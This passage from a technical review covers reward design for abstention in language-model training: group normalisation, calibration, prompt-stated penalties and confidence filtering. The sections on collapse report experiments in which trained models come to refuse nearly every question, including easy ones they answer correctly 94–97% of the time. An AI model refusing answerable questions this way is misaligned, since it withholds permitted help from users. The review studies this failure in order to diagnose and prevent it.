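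where P is the probability that the model answers, q is its chance of being right if it does, and G is the number of responses in the group. The formula holds when P is well below 1/G. The push changes sign at q = 0.5, so the effective penalty is 1 and the effective threshold is 0.5.

At λ = 4.5, the model is meant to answer only when its chance of being right is above 0.82. At a chance of 0.7, answering loses 0.65 points on average, but normalised training still encourages the model to answer if it rarely does so. When it answers more often, training correctly discourages answering. The two effects balance at an answer rate on the order of 1/G, where G is the group size. So for questions the model has a 0.5 to 0.82 chance of getting right, the abstention rate depends on the group size instead of the penalty.

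Normalisation also limits how much a developer can gain from a harsher penalty. Che and colleagues calculated the push towards abstention in groups of 256 for a question that the model answers 5% of the time, with a 30% chance of being right when it does. Raising the penalty λ from 1 to 50 roughly doubled the push with normalisation and multiplied it by 87 without it.

### Normalisation and overconfident forecasts

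Group normalisation can also distort a reward for accurate probabilities. *Uncalibrated Reasoning* (Bereket and Leskovec, 2025) trained models to forecast yes-or-no outcomes that are partly random, using the log score as the reward. The first test used a minimal simulated model and 10,000 questions in 20 categories, and each category had its own hidden frequency of "yes". GRPO drove the forecasts to 1%, the lowest available value, in categories where "yes" was less common than "no", and to 99%, the highest, where "yes" was more common.

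They then trained Qwen3-4B to predict whether reducing a gene's activity would have a strong effect on a cell, using results from real CRISPR experiments. The table compares standard GRPO with a version that doesn't divide by the standard deviation. A forecast counts as accurate if it is on the correct side of 50%.

| Task and training | ECE | AUROC | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated, GRPO | 0.239 | 0.75 | 75% |
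| Simulated, without normalisation | 0.002 | 0.82 | 75% |
| Gene experiments, GRPO | 0.292 | 0.69 | 67% |
| Gene experiments, without normalisation | 0.036 | 0.72 | 68% |

PPO also produced well-calibrated forecasts, as did RLOO, which compares each response with the average of the others in its group. Accuracy was almost the same in every case, so a developer who tracked only accuracy would have missed the problem. The gene result may overstate the damage in a carefully monitored run, because Bereket and Leskovec deliberately used a late GRPO checkpoint, after its reward on validation data had begun to fall.

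This happens because all forecasts in a group face the same outcome. Suppose the true probability is 0.7 and the model's forecasts cluster around it. Slightly higher forecasts gain reward at a rate of 1/0.7 = 1.43 when the outcome is "yes" and lose it at a rate of 1/0.3 = 3.33 when the outcome is "no". These effects balance on average, since 0.7 × 1.43 = 0.3 × 3.33. But the spread of rewards within the group is proportional to the same rates, and normalisation divides by that spread. The upward and downward pushes then have the same size, and because "yes" occurs 70% of the time, the forecasts keep rising.

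Bereket and Leskovec calculated a similar bias for the Brier score but trained only with the log score. *AlphaBet* (2026), which trains agents to forecast events, also leaves out the division. It proves that a normalised update moves forecasts towards the true probabilities only if the score has the same standard deviation under every possible outcome.

These results may not carry over fully to confidence in a model's own answers. Sampled answers to one question can differ, so a group may contain both right and wrong responses. The forecasting case is most similar when the model gives the same answer every time. Damani and colleagues' RLCR also left out the division, so its low calibration error doesn't show what normalised training would produce.

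### Why the push to answer disappears

Removing normalisation doesn't prevent a model from refusing everything. Che and colleagues describe the decision to answer by its log-odds, v = ln(P/(1 − P)). For a single question whose decision training can adjust independently, v changes at the rate

P(1 − P) × [q − λ(1 − q) − β(v − v₀)].

The first part of the bracket is the expected score from answering. The second comes from the KL term, where β is its strength and v₀ is the reference model's log-odds. Both are multiplied by P(1 − P), which approaches zero as the model stops answering.

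When a model almost never answers, training rarely samples an answer to score, so the expected score has little influence. The KL term also weakens because it is averaged over responses from the current policy. If the model abstains nearly every time, answers contribute little to that average, even if the reference model would have answered. For a reference model that answers 90% of the time, when P falls from 0.9 to 0.00001, the gap between v and v₀ grows to about 14, but P(1 − P) shrinks by a factor of 9,000.

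The KL term also penalizes refusing everything only slightly. If the reference model answers 88% of questions, the divergence at total refusal is ln(1/0.12) = 2.1. With β = 0.001, the penalty is about 0.002 points per question. Reversing the divergence, so that it averages over the reference model's responses, would make the penalty grow without limit as P approaches zero. An entropy bonus, which rewards varied responses and is commonly used to preserve exploration, weakens in the same way as the ordinary KL term.

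The equation alone doesn't lead a model to refuse easy questions. If training could adjust each question separately, the model would settle on the right decision for nearly all of them when β is small. In Che and colleagues' analysis, collapse requires three conditions:

- Answering every question loses points on average, because the model's average chance of being right is below t.
- All questions share the parameters that decide whether to answer, and the signal that distinguishes easy from hard questions is bounded.
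- Abstention is an action that the model chooses during training.

Because the model uses the same parameters for all questions, training on hard questions can also make it abstain on easy ones. Suppose that 80% of the questions have a 25% chance of a right answer, 20% have a 95% chance, and the error penalty λ is 4.5. Answering a hard question loses 3.1 points on average, and answering an easy one gains 0.7. With four hard questions for every easy one, the total push towards abstention is about 17 times as strong as the push towards answering. If the model becomes less likely to answer questions of either kind, it soon abstains on the easy ones too. It then produces too few answers to learn that answering easy questions would have scored well.

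Che and colleagues simulated this with equal numbers of questions on which the model had a 0.9 and a 0.2 chance of a correct answer. At λ = 4.5 and with a strong signal of difficulty, the ideal model would answer 47% of the questions, but the trained model answered none after 10,000 steps. At λ = 1, the average chance of 0.55 is above the threshold for answering, and the model didn't collapse into refusing everything.

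### Refusing questions that the model can answer

Che and colleagues then trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on short factual questions from TriviaQA and PopQA, with three random seeds. The training set was 80% hard questions, which the model got right 15–35% of the time, and 20% easy ones, which it got right at least 90% of the time. They used RLOO, which has no group normalisation. They also restricted the first token to two symbols, one for answering and one for refusing, which let them read the probability of answering directly from the model.

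On 500 easy questions held out from training, the median probability of answering fell from 1.0 to at most 0.008 within ten training steps, and to at most 0.00002 by step 8,000. But the model could still answer most of them correctly. When Che and colleagues forced it to answer, it was right 94–97% of the time throughout. They drew 256 forced answers to each question and found that, for 432 to 461 of the 500 questions depending on the seed, the model's accuracy was above the threshold with 95% confidence at every check.

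Che and colleagues ran a control that removed the reward signal from the hard questions but kept the KL term for those questions and the same random draws. The median probability of answering the easy questions stayed at 1.0 for all three seeds, so the penalties on hard questions must have caused the refusals on easy ones. At the end of the collapsed runs, the reward gradient was exactly zero on a fixed set of test questions and the KL gradient was below 10⁻⁹. In the control, the reward gradient had a size of 108.

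A single run with the 7-billion-parameter version also collapsed by step 10. This model was already more cautious before training, answering only about half of its answerable questions. The median stayed near 0.0001 for roughly 6,000 steps, then returned to 1.0 between steps 6,310 and 7,943. The mean recovered only to 0.65, so the model still refused many questions it could answer. Stopping this run after 5,000 steps would have produced a model that refused almost everything.

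### Moving abstention out of training

To fix this, Che and colleagues propose requiring the model to answer every question and report its confidence during training, then withholding answers below the confidence threshold when the model is in use. The reward combines the Brier score with a bonus of 2 for a right answer. If the model reports confidence c and its true chance of being right is q, the slope of the expected reward with respect to c is 2(q − c), which is large whenever c is far from q. This slope has no factor that goes to zero when the model stops answering.

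| Model | Coverage after applying the threshold | Accuracy | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion, before → after | 0.47 → 0.78–0.81 | 0.43 → 0.69 | 0.27 → 0.22 |
| 7 billion, after | 0.98 | 0.94 | 0.05 |

The repair avoided total refusal, but these figures are weak evidence that the confidence scores were informative. If the accuracy and Brier scores come from the same questions, a constant confidence equal to the model's accuracy would have given Brier scores of about 0.21 and 0.05. In a shorter run of the smaller model with a different optimiser, coverage rose to 0.60 and accuracy to 0.57, but the Brier score stayed near 0.27. Che and colleagues attribute this to the linear probe that reads confidence from the model's internal state.

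Another fix, *UCPO* (Zeng, Huang and colleagues, 2026), keeps abstention as an action. It normalises the rewards of right and wrong answers separately from those of abstentions, and skips any group that doesn't contain both a right and a wrong answer. Groups of only errors and abstentions therefore no longer push the model to abstain. After UCPO training on mathematics, Llama 3.1 8B had an average selective accuracy of 28%, against 19% for the untrained model and 20% after correctness-only training.

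### Why many runs at λ = 1 don't collapse

The language-model experiments used one model family, and Che and colleagues designed the training data to meet their conditions. The restricted first token also makes refusing unusually easy to learn, because a single choice ends the response. The experiments used ordinary language models, in which the same weights determine both whether to answer and what to say, but the proof doesn't cover such models.

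Other researchers have seen similar behaviour with free-form responses. Gao and colleagues call it an "abstention trap" and report that models trained with the fixed reward at λ = 1 often abstain on every question early in training, after which all rewards in a group are equal and learning stops. Their final models still answered some questions. When Zeng and colleagues gave abstentions half or more of the reward for a right answer (λ ≥ 1), Llama's abstention rate on mathematics rose to 100% during training, while that of Qwen3-8B stayed near zero. Both teams used normalised GRPO, so we can't use their results to separate the effect of losing the penalty's size from that of the vanishing push to answer.

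TruthRL and TIAR nevertheless reduced errors at λ = 1 without total refusal. Che and colleagues see no contradiction, because replacing the penalty with an effective penalty of 1 changes nothing when the penalty is already 1. Retrieved documents or selected questions may also have made the models right often enough that answering earned more reward on average than abstaining.

Earlier results can test that explanation. The table compares the threshold with the share of attempts the model got right before training. These shares come from test questions, so they only approximate accuracy on the training data. Abstention rates also come from test questions, except in Zeng and colleagues' runs, where they come from training.

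| Study and model | λ | Threshold | Attempts right before training | Abstention after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zeng and colleagues, Qwen 8B | 1 | 50% | 75% | near 0% |
| Jha and colleagues, Qwen 4B | 1 | 50% | 71% | 16% |
| Same | 1.9 | 66% | 71% | 41% |
| Wei and colleagues, Llama 8B with documents | 1 | 50% | 53% | 24% |
| Jha and colleagues, Granite 2B | 1 | 50% | 48% | 78% |
| Gao and colleagues, Llama 8B | 1 | 50% | 41% | 54% |
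| Gao and colleagues, Qwen 7B | 1 | 50% | 34% | 83% |
| Jha and colleagues, Granite 2B | 1.9 | 66% | 48% | 100% |
| Wei and colleagues, Llama 8B with documents | 3 | 75% | 53% | 34% |
| Zeng and colleagues, Llama 8B | 1 | 50% | 19% | 100% |

Every model that was right often enough to score better on average by answering than by abstaining still answered most questions. Most of the others abstained on more than half, and two abstained on all of them. This fits the theory, but weaker models should abstain more anyway, so it doesn't show that the refusals were unwarranted. The Llama model at λ = 3 was an exception, abstaining on only 34% of questions despite being well below that accuracy threshold. Normalisation may have hidden much of the increase in its penalty.

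Che and colleagues also apply the condition to frontier models. They count at least 33 models in the launch version of AA-Omniscience that scored below zero at λ = 1, and infer that penalty training on such questions would initially push these models towards refusal. The inference depends on each model abstaining below a sharp confidence threshold, which the benchmark can't confirm. The leading models now score well above zero.

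### Signs of collapse during training

Mean reward is a poor warning sign because it rises as the model shifts toward refusing everything. In the example with 80% hard questions, answering everything earns about −2.4 points per question and refusing everything earns 0. The reward curve therefore climbs and then flattens just below zero, much as it might if the model were learning to abstain well.

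Average coverage is also hard to interpret, since the ideal model in that example would answer only the easy 20% of questions. A developer can instead set aside questions that the model reliably gets right and track its probability of answering them. If that probability falls while the model's accuracy on them when forced to answer stays above the threshold, the refusals are unwarranted.

Another warning sign is the share of groups in which every response is an abstention. When the model answers once in a thousand responses, 99.2% of groups of eight contain no answer and contribute nothing to the reward gradient. Some training systems discard these groups and sample more, but Che and colleagues prove that this doesn't change the average reward gradient per sampled response. A small KL divergence is also weak evidence that the model still answers questions, because refusing everything may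 add only about 2 to it.

*To Answer or to Abstain* (2026) trains search agents and compares the refusal rate in each batch with the rate expected from the model's ability. It estimates that ability before abstention training by measuring how often a version of the model that always answers gets each question right. If the model refuses much more often than expected, the method lowers the reward for abstaining, to as little as −1. Such monitoring has to start with the first updates, because Che and colleagues' models stopped answering within ten training steps.

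## Can one model follow different penalties stated in the prompt?

A model trained at one penalty makes one trade-off between errors and coverage, so a developer who wants a different trade-off has to train another model. Stating the penalty in the prompt would avoid this if the model adjusted its behaviour accordingly. Without special training, current models become more cautious when a prompt mentions penalties, but they respond only weakly to the size of the penalty. With a training method published in October 2026, models of 4 and 30 billion parameters learned to respond to the size, although they often fell short of the accuracy specified in the prompt.

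### Stated rewards without training

Zong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *I-CALM*, tested a prompt with three parts: a request for the model's confidence, the points for each outcome, and five norms, such as telling the truth and not making assumptions without evidence. In the main version, a correct answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses 1 and "I don't know" earns 0.4, so answering has the higher expected score only when the chance of being correct is above (0.4 + 1)/2 = 0.7. After any abstention, the model must give its best guess and its confidence in that guess, so the researchers have a forced answer to every question.

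The table shows results for GPT-5 mini on PopQA, a set of 14,267 factual questions, many about obscure subjects. The last column gives ECE on all questions, including the best guesses.

| Prompt | Coverage | Wrong ÷ answered | Wrong ÷ all questions | ECE, answered | ECE, forced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question only | 97% | 53% | 52% | – | – |
| Permission to say "I don't know" | 29% | 22% | 6% | – | – |
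| Confidence, +1 and −1 | 85% | 49% | 41% | 0.14 | 0.13 |
| Same, with +0.4 for abstaining | 69% | 42% | 29% | 0.15 | 0.12 |
| Same, with norms (full I-CALM) | 56% | 36% | 20% | 0.15 | 0.10 |
| I-CALM without points | 76% | 43% | 33% | 0.21 | 0.17 |
| I-CALM without confidence | 25% | 26% | 7% | – | – |

Adding the abstention reward and the norms cut the wrong-answer rate from 41% to 20%, but the model also gave about one fewer correct answer for every three errors it avoided. The improvement came from withholding answers that were more likely than average to be wrong, not from greater knowledge. When its best guesses count as answers, the model got about 55% of the questions wrong under all three prompts that build up to I-CALM.

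ECE on answered questions barely changed, while forced-answer ECE fell from 0.13 to 0.10. Accuracy was nearly constant, so the model's stated confidence must have changed somewhat. One possible reason is that the model gave low confidence, often near 0.3, to answers it had already labelled as guesses.

The effect varies by model. When told only that it could say "I don't know", Llama 3 8B abstained on 99.8% of the questions, but with the full I-CALM prompt it answered 45% of them. In 14 of the 15 combinations of model and question set that Zong and colleagues tested, the full prompt separated likely errors from likely correct answers better than the versions without norms.

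### Changing the stated reward

A model that followed the stated scoring rule would answer fewer questions as the reward for abstaining rose. Zong and colleagues varied that reward from 0.2 to 0.8 in the full prompt and kept the other points at +1 and −1. The last two columns of the table below compare GPT-5 mini's average score with what it would have earned by abstaining on every question.

| Reward for abstaining | Threshold | Coverage | Selective accuracy | Average score | Score for always abstaining |
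|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.6 | 59% | 63% | 0.24 | 0.20 |
| 0.4 | 0.7 | 56% | 64% | 0.34 | 0.40 |
| 0.6 | 0.8 | 59% | 62% | 0.39 | 0.60 |
| 0.8 | 0.9 | 61% | 62% | 0.46 | 0.80 |

Coverage barely changed as the threshold varied, and it was highest at the strictest threshold. At three of the four rewards, the model would have scored more by never answering. Multiplying all the points by 10, 100 or 1,000 leaves the threshold at 0.7, but coverage ranged from 51% to 58% across those prompts, which is at least as much variation as changing the threshold produced.

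More extreme point values had some effect on when GPT-5 mini abstained, but not the correct one. A reward of 100 for a correct answer lowers the confidence threshold for answering to about 0.01, and a penalty of 100 for a wrong answer raises it to about 0.99. The model abstained on 40% of the questions it would have got wrong in the first case and 47% in the second, compared with 48% at the ordinary point values. Offering 40 points for abstaining raised this share to 78%. But that reward makes abstaining the best choice on every question, and the model still answered 68% of the questions it would have got right.

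The prompt may be part of the cause, because it also includes an instruction to say "I don't know" if the model truly doesn't know. A model that followed this instruction literally would ignore the points whenever it had a plausible answer. Zong and colleagues also ran GPT-5 mini with minimal reasoning, so it had little opportunity to work out the threshold.

### Frontier models and severe penalties

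Kalai and colleagues found a clearer response when they stated the scoring rule in SimpleQA questions. They tested Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 at thresholds of 0, 0.5, 0.75 and 0.9, and the models abstained more as the threshold rose. At λ = 1, stating the rule raised GPT-5's average score from 0.05 to 0.18 and Grok 4's from 0.02 to 0.22. Gemini 3 Pro, which already scored 0.43, gained only 0.03. When the prompt instead said to make a best guess because errors carried no penalty, Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy rose from 37% to 46%.

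The models answered fewer questions when the prompt stated a higher penalty, but they still answered too many. At λ = 3 and λ = 9, all four scored below zero, so each would have done better by abstaining on every question.

Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, found less adjustment. Models still rarely abstained as the stated penalty rose, and their scores became strongly negative. Their accuracy and stated confidence also barely changed. Telling the models to use their stated confidence when deciding whether to answer made a negligible difference. Applying the optimal rule to that confidence afterwards could improve scores on very hard questions, so the confidence contained useful information that the models' decisions did not reflect. Mohamadi and colleagues likewise call frontier models "penalty-blind" when penalties are stated in the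 prompt.

Models may struggle partly because they have to use the stated points to decide whether to answer. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026) describes an earlier experiment with multiple-choice questions in which frontier models refused more often as the penalty grew, but still didn't always make the choices that would maximise their score. They chose better when the researchers posed the decision on its own, or split the task into answering, estimating confidence and calculating the expected score. This suggests models can do the calculation but don't reliably do it while answering a question.

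### Training with a different threshold for each question

Wu and colleagues tried to train a model to make this adjustment automatically, using a method they call Explicit Risk Thresholding. For each training question, they drew a threshold t at random between 0 and 1 and told the model to answer only if its confidence was above t. The prompt also stated the penalty for a wrong answer, t/(1 − t), and the reward applied that penalty, so following the instruction maximized expected reward.

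They trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct with GRPO on mathematics problems and tested it on AIME 2024 at several points up to step 60. The wrong-answer rate fell during training, but neither it nor the abstention rate changed with the threshold in the prompt. At t = 0, where wrong answers carried no penalty, the model still abstained too often and was often less accurate than a model trained on correctness alone. At t = 1, where it should have abstained unless certain, it still gave wrong answers.

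Wu and colleagues attribute the failure to noisy optimisation. The threshold changes from question to question, so the same response can earn very different rewards, which makes it hard to train the model to follow one coherent strategy for the whole range. Mohamadi and colleagues also found that a single model trained on varying penalties did worse than models trained for one penalty each.

### Keeping the size of the penalty in the training signal

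In *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets*, Zefeng He and colleagues argue instead that the model could have learned the task, but that GRPO's group normalisation hid the size of the penalty in most groups.

Groups containing right answers, wrong answers and abstentions do keep some of this information, but they were rare in training and became rarer. Doubling the group size from 8 to 16 responses produced more of them on mathematics, as expected, but the abstention rates at different thresholds still largely overlapped.

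Their method, RLEC, therefore subtracts the group's mean reward but doesn't divide by the standard deviation. Without that division, larger penalties produce larger advantages. In the earlier group of six wrong answers and two abstentions, each abstention has an advantage of 6.75 at t = 0.9 but only 0.08 at t = 0.1. All thresholds share the same model weights, so a few groups with high thresholds can outweigh the rest and make training unstable.

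To control this, Zefeng He and colleagues multiply all three rewards by (1 − t)ᵇ, where b is a number from 0 to 1 that sets how strongly to shrink the rewards at high thresholds. A correct answer then earns (1 − t)ᵇ, a wrong one −t(1 − t)ᵇ⁻¹ and an abstention still 0. If the model has probability q of being right, its expected reward from answering is

q(1 − t)ᵇ − (1 − q)t(1 − t)ᵇ⁻¹ = (1 − t)ᵇ⁻¹ × (q − t).

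The first factor is positive whenever t is below 1, so the sign depends only on q − t. Answering beats abstaining exactly when q is above t, whatever the value of b. The scaling changes how much each question influences training, but not the best decision for that question.

| Threshold | Right / wrong, b = 0 | Right / wrong, b = 0.5 | Right / wrong, b = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1 / −0.11 | 0.95 / −0.11 | 0.90 / −0.10 |
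| 0.5 | 1 / −1 | 0.71 / −0.71 | 0.50 / −0.50 |
| 0.9 | 1 / −9 | 0.32 / −2.85 | 0.10 / −0.90 |

With b = 1, no reward is larger than 1 in size, but the signal that distinguishes the thresholds is also weaker. The rewards for right and wrong answers always differ by 1, so a group without abstentions trains the model the same way at every threshold. RLEC raises b steadily from 0 to 1 during training, so the model gets the stronger signal early, when it has to learn to tell the thresholds apart, and the more stable one later.

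### Response to the target

Zefeng He and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base and Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base on 30,000 mathematics and HotpotQA questions for five passes. The prompt contained a confidence target, such as 0.75, and an instruction to answer "I am not sure" if the model's confidence was below the target. It did not include the points. One question in ten had a target of 0, and the rest had targets drawn evenly up to 0.9.

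As the target rose from 0.1 to 0.9, the 4-billion-parameter model's average abstention rate across eight benchmarks rose from about 19% to 49%, and its selective accuracy rose from about 68% to 81%. Models trained on correctness alone, with TruthRL's fixed penalty or with Explicit Risk Thresholding hardly responded to the target. The Explicit Risk Thresholding result reproduces the failure Wu and colleagues reported, but in a much longer training run, so stopping training too early probably did not cause that failure.

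The table breaks down the 4-billion-parameter model's results. The shortfall is the number of points by which selective accuracy fell below the target, or zero if the model met it. For example, a selective accuracy of 81% misses a target of 90% by 9 points. The score at a target t is 1 − t for a right answer, −t for a wrong one and 0 for an abstention. Both measures are averaged over ten targets from 0 to 0.9.

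| Test | Forced-answer accuracy | Average shortfall | Score, RLEC | Score, correctness only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 92.2% | 0 | 0.477 | 0.480 |
| MATH-500 | 70.5% | 0 | 0.333 | 0.261 |
| HotpotQA | 67.6% | 1.0 | 0.264 | 0.237 |
| MMLU-Pro, science | 67.4% | 1.5 | 0.262 | 0.237 |
| GPQA | 36.2% | 15.7 | −0.016 | −0.090 |
| AIME 2024 | 19.8% | 9.0 | 0.056 | −0.162 |
| AA-Omniscience | 14.2% | 25.9 | −0.048 | −0.173 |
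| SimpleQA Verified | 4.8% | 38.1 | −0.107 | −0.213 |
| All questions together | 57.4% | 1.3 | 0.214 | 0.167 |

The largest failures were on factual recall, with an average shortfall on SimpleQA Verified of 38 points out of a possible 45. On three of the tests, the model would have scored higher by always abstaining. It abstained more than the correctness-only model but couldn't reliably identify the few facts it knew. The AIME shortfall of 9.0 may exaggerate the failure, because the measure counts no answers as zero accuracy. A model that met every target up to 0.8 and answered nothing at 0.9 would get the same figure.

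Learning to follow targets had little effect on accuracy. With a target of 0, the 4-billion-parameter model answered 57.4% of all questions correctly, compared with 58.2% after correctness-only training. The 30-billion-parameter model answered 64.1% correctly, compared with 64.0%. The larger model's average shortfall over all questions was only 0.1 points, but its shortfall on SimpleQA Verified was still 37 points, so greater size did not solve the problem with factual recall.

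These results weaken Mohamadi and colleagues' argument that a single model lacks the capacity to serve several risk preferences. But they don't show that one adjustable model is as good as several specialised ones, because Zefeng He and colleagues did not train a separate model for each target.

### Which changes mattered

Restoring group normalisation made the abstention rates at targets of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9 nearly identical again. This is the strongest evidence for the diagnosis, because the rest of the method stayed the same. The evidence for gradually raising b is weaker:

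| Version | Separation between targets during training | Forced-answer accuracy | AIME accuracy | Average shortfall | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| b rises from 0 to 1 | Clear from about midway | 57.4% | 19.8% | 1.3 | 0.214 |
| b = 0 | Early, with sharp fluctuations | 57.0% | 16.3% | 1.0 | 0.222 |
| b = 0.5 | Only after about 400 steps | 57.2% | 15.6% | 0.8 | 0.222 |
| b = 1 | Almost none | 58.3% | 19.4% | 2.9 | 0.198 |

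Both b = 0 and b = 0.5 ended with slightly better scores and smaller shortfalls than the schedule. Zefeng He and colleagues chose the schedule because it preserved more accuracy, chiefly on AIME, where it led by about 4 points, or roughly one problem. Each version had only one training run, so these differences could easily be chance. The failure at b = 1 is more informative because it shows that a reward can have the correct threshold at every target and still give too weak a signal for the model to learn that threshold.

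### Small changes in the target

Zefeng He and colleagues also tested RLEC on AIME 2024 and 2025 at every target from 0 to 0.95 in steps of 0.01, with 1,024 samples for each target. Abstention rose steadily as the target increased, and selective accuracy generally met or exceeded the target. At low targets, the model withheld many wrong answers while its share of correct answers hardly changed. The curves continued smoothly between 0.90 and 0.95, although training included no targets that high.

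The model had therefore done more than memorise a few levels of caution. But AIME is mathematics, which also made up half of the training data, and the two years together have only 60 problems. Taking many samples smooths the curves but does not make the problems more varied.

Another test suggests that how often the model abstains depends on its actual ability. When the researchers raised the response limit from about 4,000 to 16,000 tokens in training and testing, the larger model's forced-answer accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 27% to 39%. The model also abstained less at a target of 0.9 on held-out mathematics problems from the training collection.

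### Decisions at many targets as a test of calibration

RLEC models never state a probability, so ECE can't be calculated for them in the usual way. But the target at which a model stops answering a question still shows its estimate of the probability that its answer is right. An evaluator could collect the questions that a model answers at a target of 0.6 but not at 0.7, and check whether 60–70% of its answers to them at 0.6 are right. Repeating this for each pair of neighbouring targets would give a reliability diagram.

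Zefeng He and colleagues used the rise in abstention between neighbouring targets to estimate how many questions fall in each range of implied confidence, but did not report accuracy within each range. The averages for the 4-billion-parameter model allow a rough check. When the target rose from 0.1 to 0.9, the model stopped answering about 30% of the questions. Correct answers fell from about 55% of all questions to 41%, and wrong ones from 26% to 10%, so a little under half of the withdrawn answers would have been right. That is within the implied range of 10–90%, but such a wide range is easy to satisfy. At a target of 0.9, each remaining answer should have had at least a 90% chance of being right, but only 81% were right, so the model was overconfident about them.

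When the target rises, a calibrated model should withdraw answers whose accuracy is between the old and new targets. Meeting the target is a weaker test of calibration, because a model can do so without adjusting its answers to the target. The correctness-only model had no shortfall on GSM8K at any target because it got 93% of the problems right. A model that abstains far too often can also meet a target.

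A single decision to answer or abstain gives a user much less information than a stated probability. A user who sets a target of 0.75 and receives an answer learns only that the model's estimate was above 0.75. To find out whether it was closer to 0.76 or 0.99, they would have to ask again at higher targets.

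## Is it better to train abstention or to filter answers by stated confidence?

A developer who wants fewer wrong answers can train a model to abstain, or have it state its confidence in every answer and withhold those below a threshold. In the closest comparison so far, the two designs had almost the same error rate at equal coverage. They differed more in how well the model's caution matched what the user asked for, and both became unreliable on unfamiliar kinds of question.

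### The risk–coverage curve

The risk–coverage curve shows the share of answered questions that a model gets wrong (the risk) at each level of coverage, as the confidence threshold falls. Suppose a model answers 100 questions at five levels of confidence, with 20 answers at each level:

| Answers released | Right among them | Coverage so far | Risk so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most confident 20 | 19 | 20% | 5% |
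| Next 20 | 17 | 40% | 10% |
| Next 20 | 14 | 60% | 17% |
| Next 20 | 10 | 80% | 25% |
| Least confident 20 | 6 | 100% | 34% |

The average of the five risks, 0.18, approximates the area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC). If confidence carried no information, risk would be about 34% at every coverage and the area would be 0.34. Even a perfect ranking would give about 0.10, because all 34 wrong answers are included by the time coverage reaches 100%. AURC therefore depends on accuracy as well as ranking.

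The curve depends only on the order of the answers. Any rescaling of confidence that keeps the order leaves it unchanged, while ECE can take almost any value:

| Confidence stated at the five levels | AURC | ECE | Released at a threshold of 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99, 0.97, 0.95, 0.93, 0.91 | 0.18 | 0.29 | 100 answers, 66% right |
| 0.95, 0.85, 0.70, 0.50, 0.30 | 0.18 | 0 | 40 answers, 90% right |
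| 0.09, 0.07, 0.05, 0.03, 0.01 | 0.18 | 0.61 | none |

Calibration still matters to a user who sets the threshold by treating confidence as a probability. If the user has enough labelled questions, they can use those to find the threshold that gives the risk they want, so they don't need calibration.

A model trained at one fixed penalty gives a single point on this graph, and a model that follows stated targets gives one point per target. The fair comparison for each point is the point on the filter's curve with the same coverage.

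### Stated targets or a threshold on confidence

*Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* compares RLEC, which puts the accuracy target in the prompt and lets the model decide whether to answer, with RLCR, which trains the model to state an accurate confidence. For RLCR, a rule outside the model withheld every answer whose stated confidence was below the target.

The table gives the average shortfall from the target, which the paper calls average overconfidence, and the utility score, both calculated over all questions from the eight benchmarks. At target t, a right answer scores 1 − t and a wrong one scores −t.

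| Model size and training | Average shortfall, points | Utility score |
|---|---|---|
| 4 billion, correctness only | 4.9 | 0.167 |
| 4 billion, RLCR with threshold | 9.0 | 0.235 |
| 4 billion, RLEC | 1.3 | 0.214 |
| 30 billion, correctness only | 4.5 | 0.195 |
| 30 billion, RLCR with threshold | 2.5 | 0.236 |
| 30 billion, RLEC | 0.1 | 0.261 |

RLEC had the smaller shortfall at both model sizes but the lower utility at 4 billion parameters. Forced-answer accuracy doesn't explain the differences, because the two methods' scores on it were within about 0.1 points of each other at each size.

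At 4 billion parameters, RLCR has a large shortfall because a model that answers no questions at a target is scored as having zero accuracy there. Answering nothing at a target of 0.9 adds 9 points to the average shortfall. RLCR's shortfall was exactly 9 points on all questions together, and on each of GSM8K, MATH-500, AIME and the MMLU-Pro science questions, so it apparently never stated a confidence of 0.9 or more on them. This lowered its utility only slightly, since a right answer at a target of 0.9 earns only 0.1.

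RLEC's higher utility at 30 billion parameters came almost entirely from factual questions. RLEC scored −0.015 on AA-Omniscience and 0.258 on HotpotQA, while RLCR scored −0.173 and 0.218. On mathematics and science, RLCR matched or slightly outscored RLEC. But at 4 billion parameters, RLCR scored higher than RLEC on AA-Omniscience. Each method was trained only once at each size, so variation between runs could have caused this reversal.

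The utility score doesn't obviously favour either method, because RLCR's reward is proportional to the average score over all targets, and RLEC's reward at the end of training is the score at the stated target.

At equal coverage, the two 30-billion-parameter models had nearly the same risk. RLEC's was slightly lower with questions weighted equally, and RLCR's was slightly lower with benchmarks weighted equally. The models therefore seem to separate right answers from wrong ones about equally well, and much of RLEC's advantage comes from choosing a more suitable coverage for each target. Recalibrating RLCR's confidence on labelled questions might remove some of that advantage, but Zefeng He and colleagues did not test this.

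However, recalibration couldn't give RLCR every operating point. In the AIME test, RLCR's confidence values were all multiples of 0.1, although the prompt allowed any number of decimals. A threshold can't separate answers that share a value, so even the strictest filter keeps every answer with the highest value. RLEC reached lower coverage than this filter, and with it lower risk.

Filtering also has practical advantages. Every threshold can be tested on one set of responses, whereas with RLEC the model has to answer the questions again for each new target. Requiring an answer during training also keeps the model from learning to refuse every question, which is why Che and colleagues proposed it as a fix.

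### A second model that selects answers

A separate model can supply the confidence used for filtering. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* left Qwen3-14B's answers fixed and trained a copy of the model to judge them. The original model produced four answers to each of 2,000 TriviaQA questions, and the copy learned from these 8,000 examples to predict whether an answer was correct. The researchers then used another 500 questions to convert the copy's output to a probability. The system showed an answer only if that probability was above a threshold.

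They compared this selector with a filter based on the original model's P(True) score and with four versions of reinforcement learning. The table uses the same utility score as above and averages results over thresholds of 0.65 and 0.85 and, for trained methods, over three random seeds.

| Method | TriviaQA coverage | Wrong ÷ answered | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold in the prompt, no training | 79.4% | 42.9% | −0.141 |
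| Reinforcement learning, one threshold per question | 31.0% | 25.7% | −0.001 |
| Reinforcement learning, three thresholds per question | 27.6% | 22.1% | 0.009 |
| Same, with a fixed penalty | 46.3% | 31.0% | −0.027 |
| P(True) filter, uncalibrated | 71.0% | 35.7% | −0.075 |
| P(True) filter, calibrated | 20.2% | 23.0% | 0.024 |
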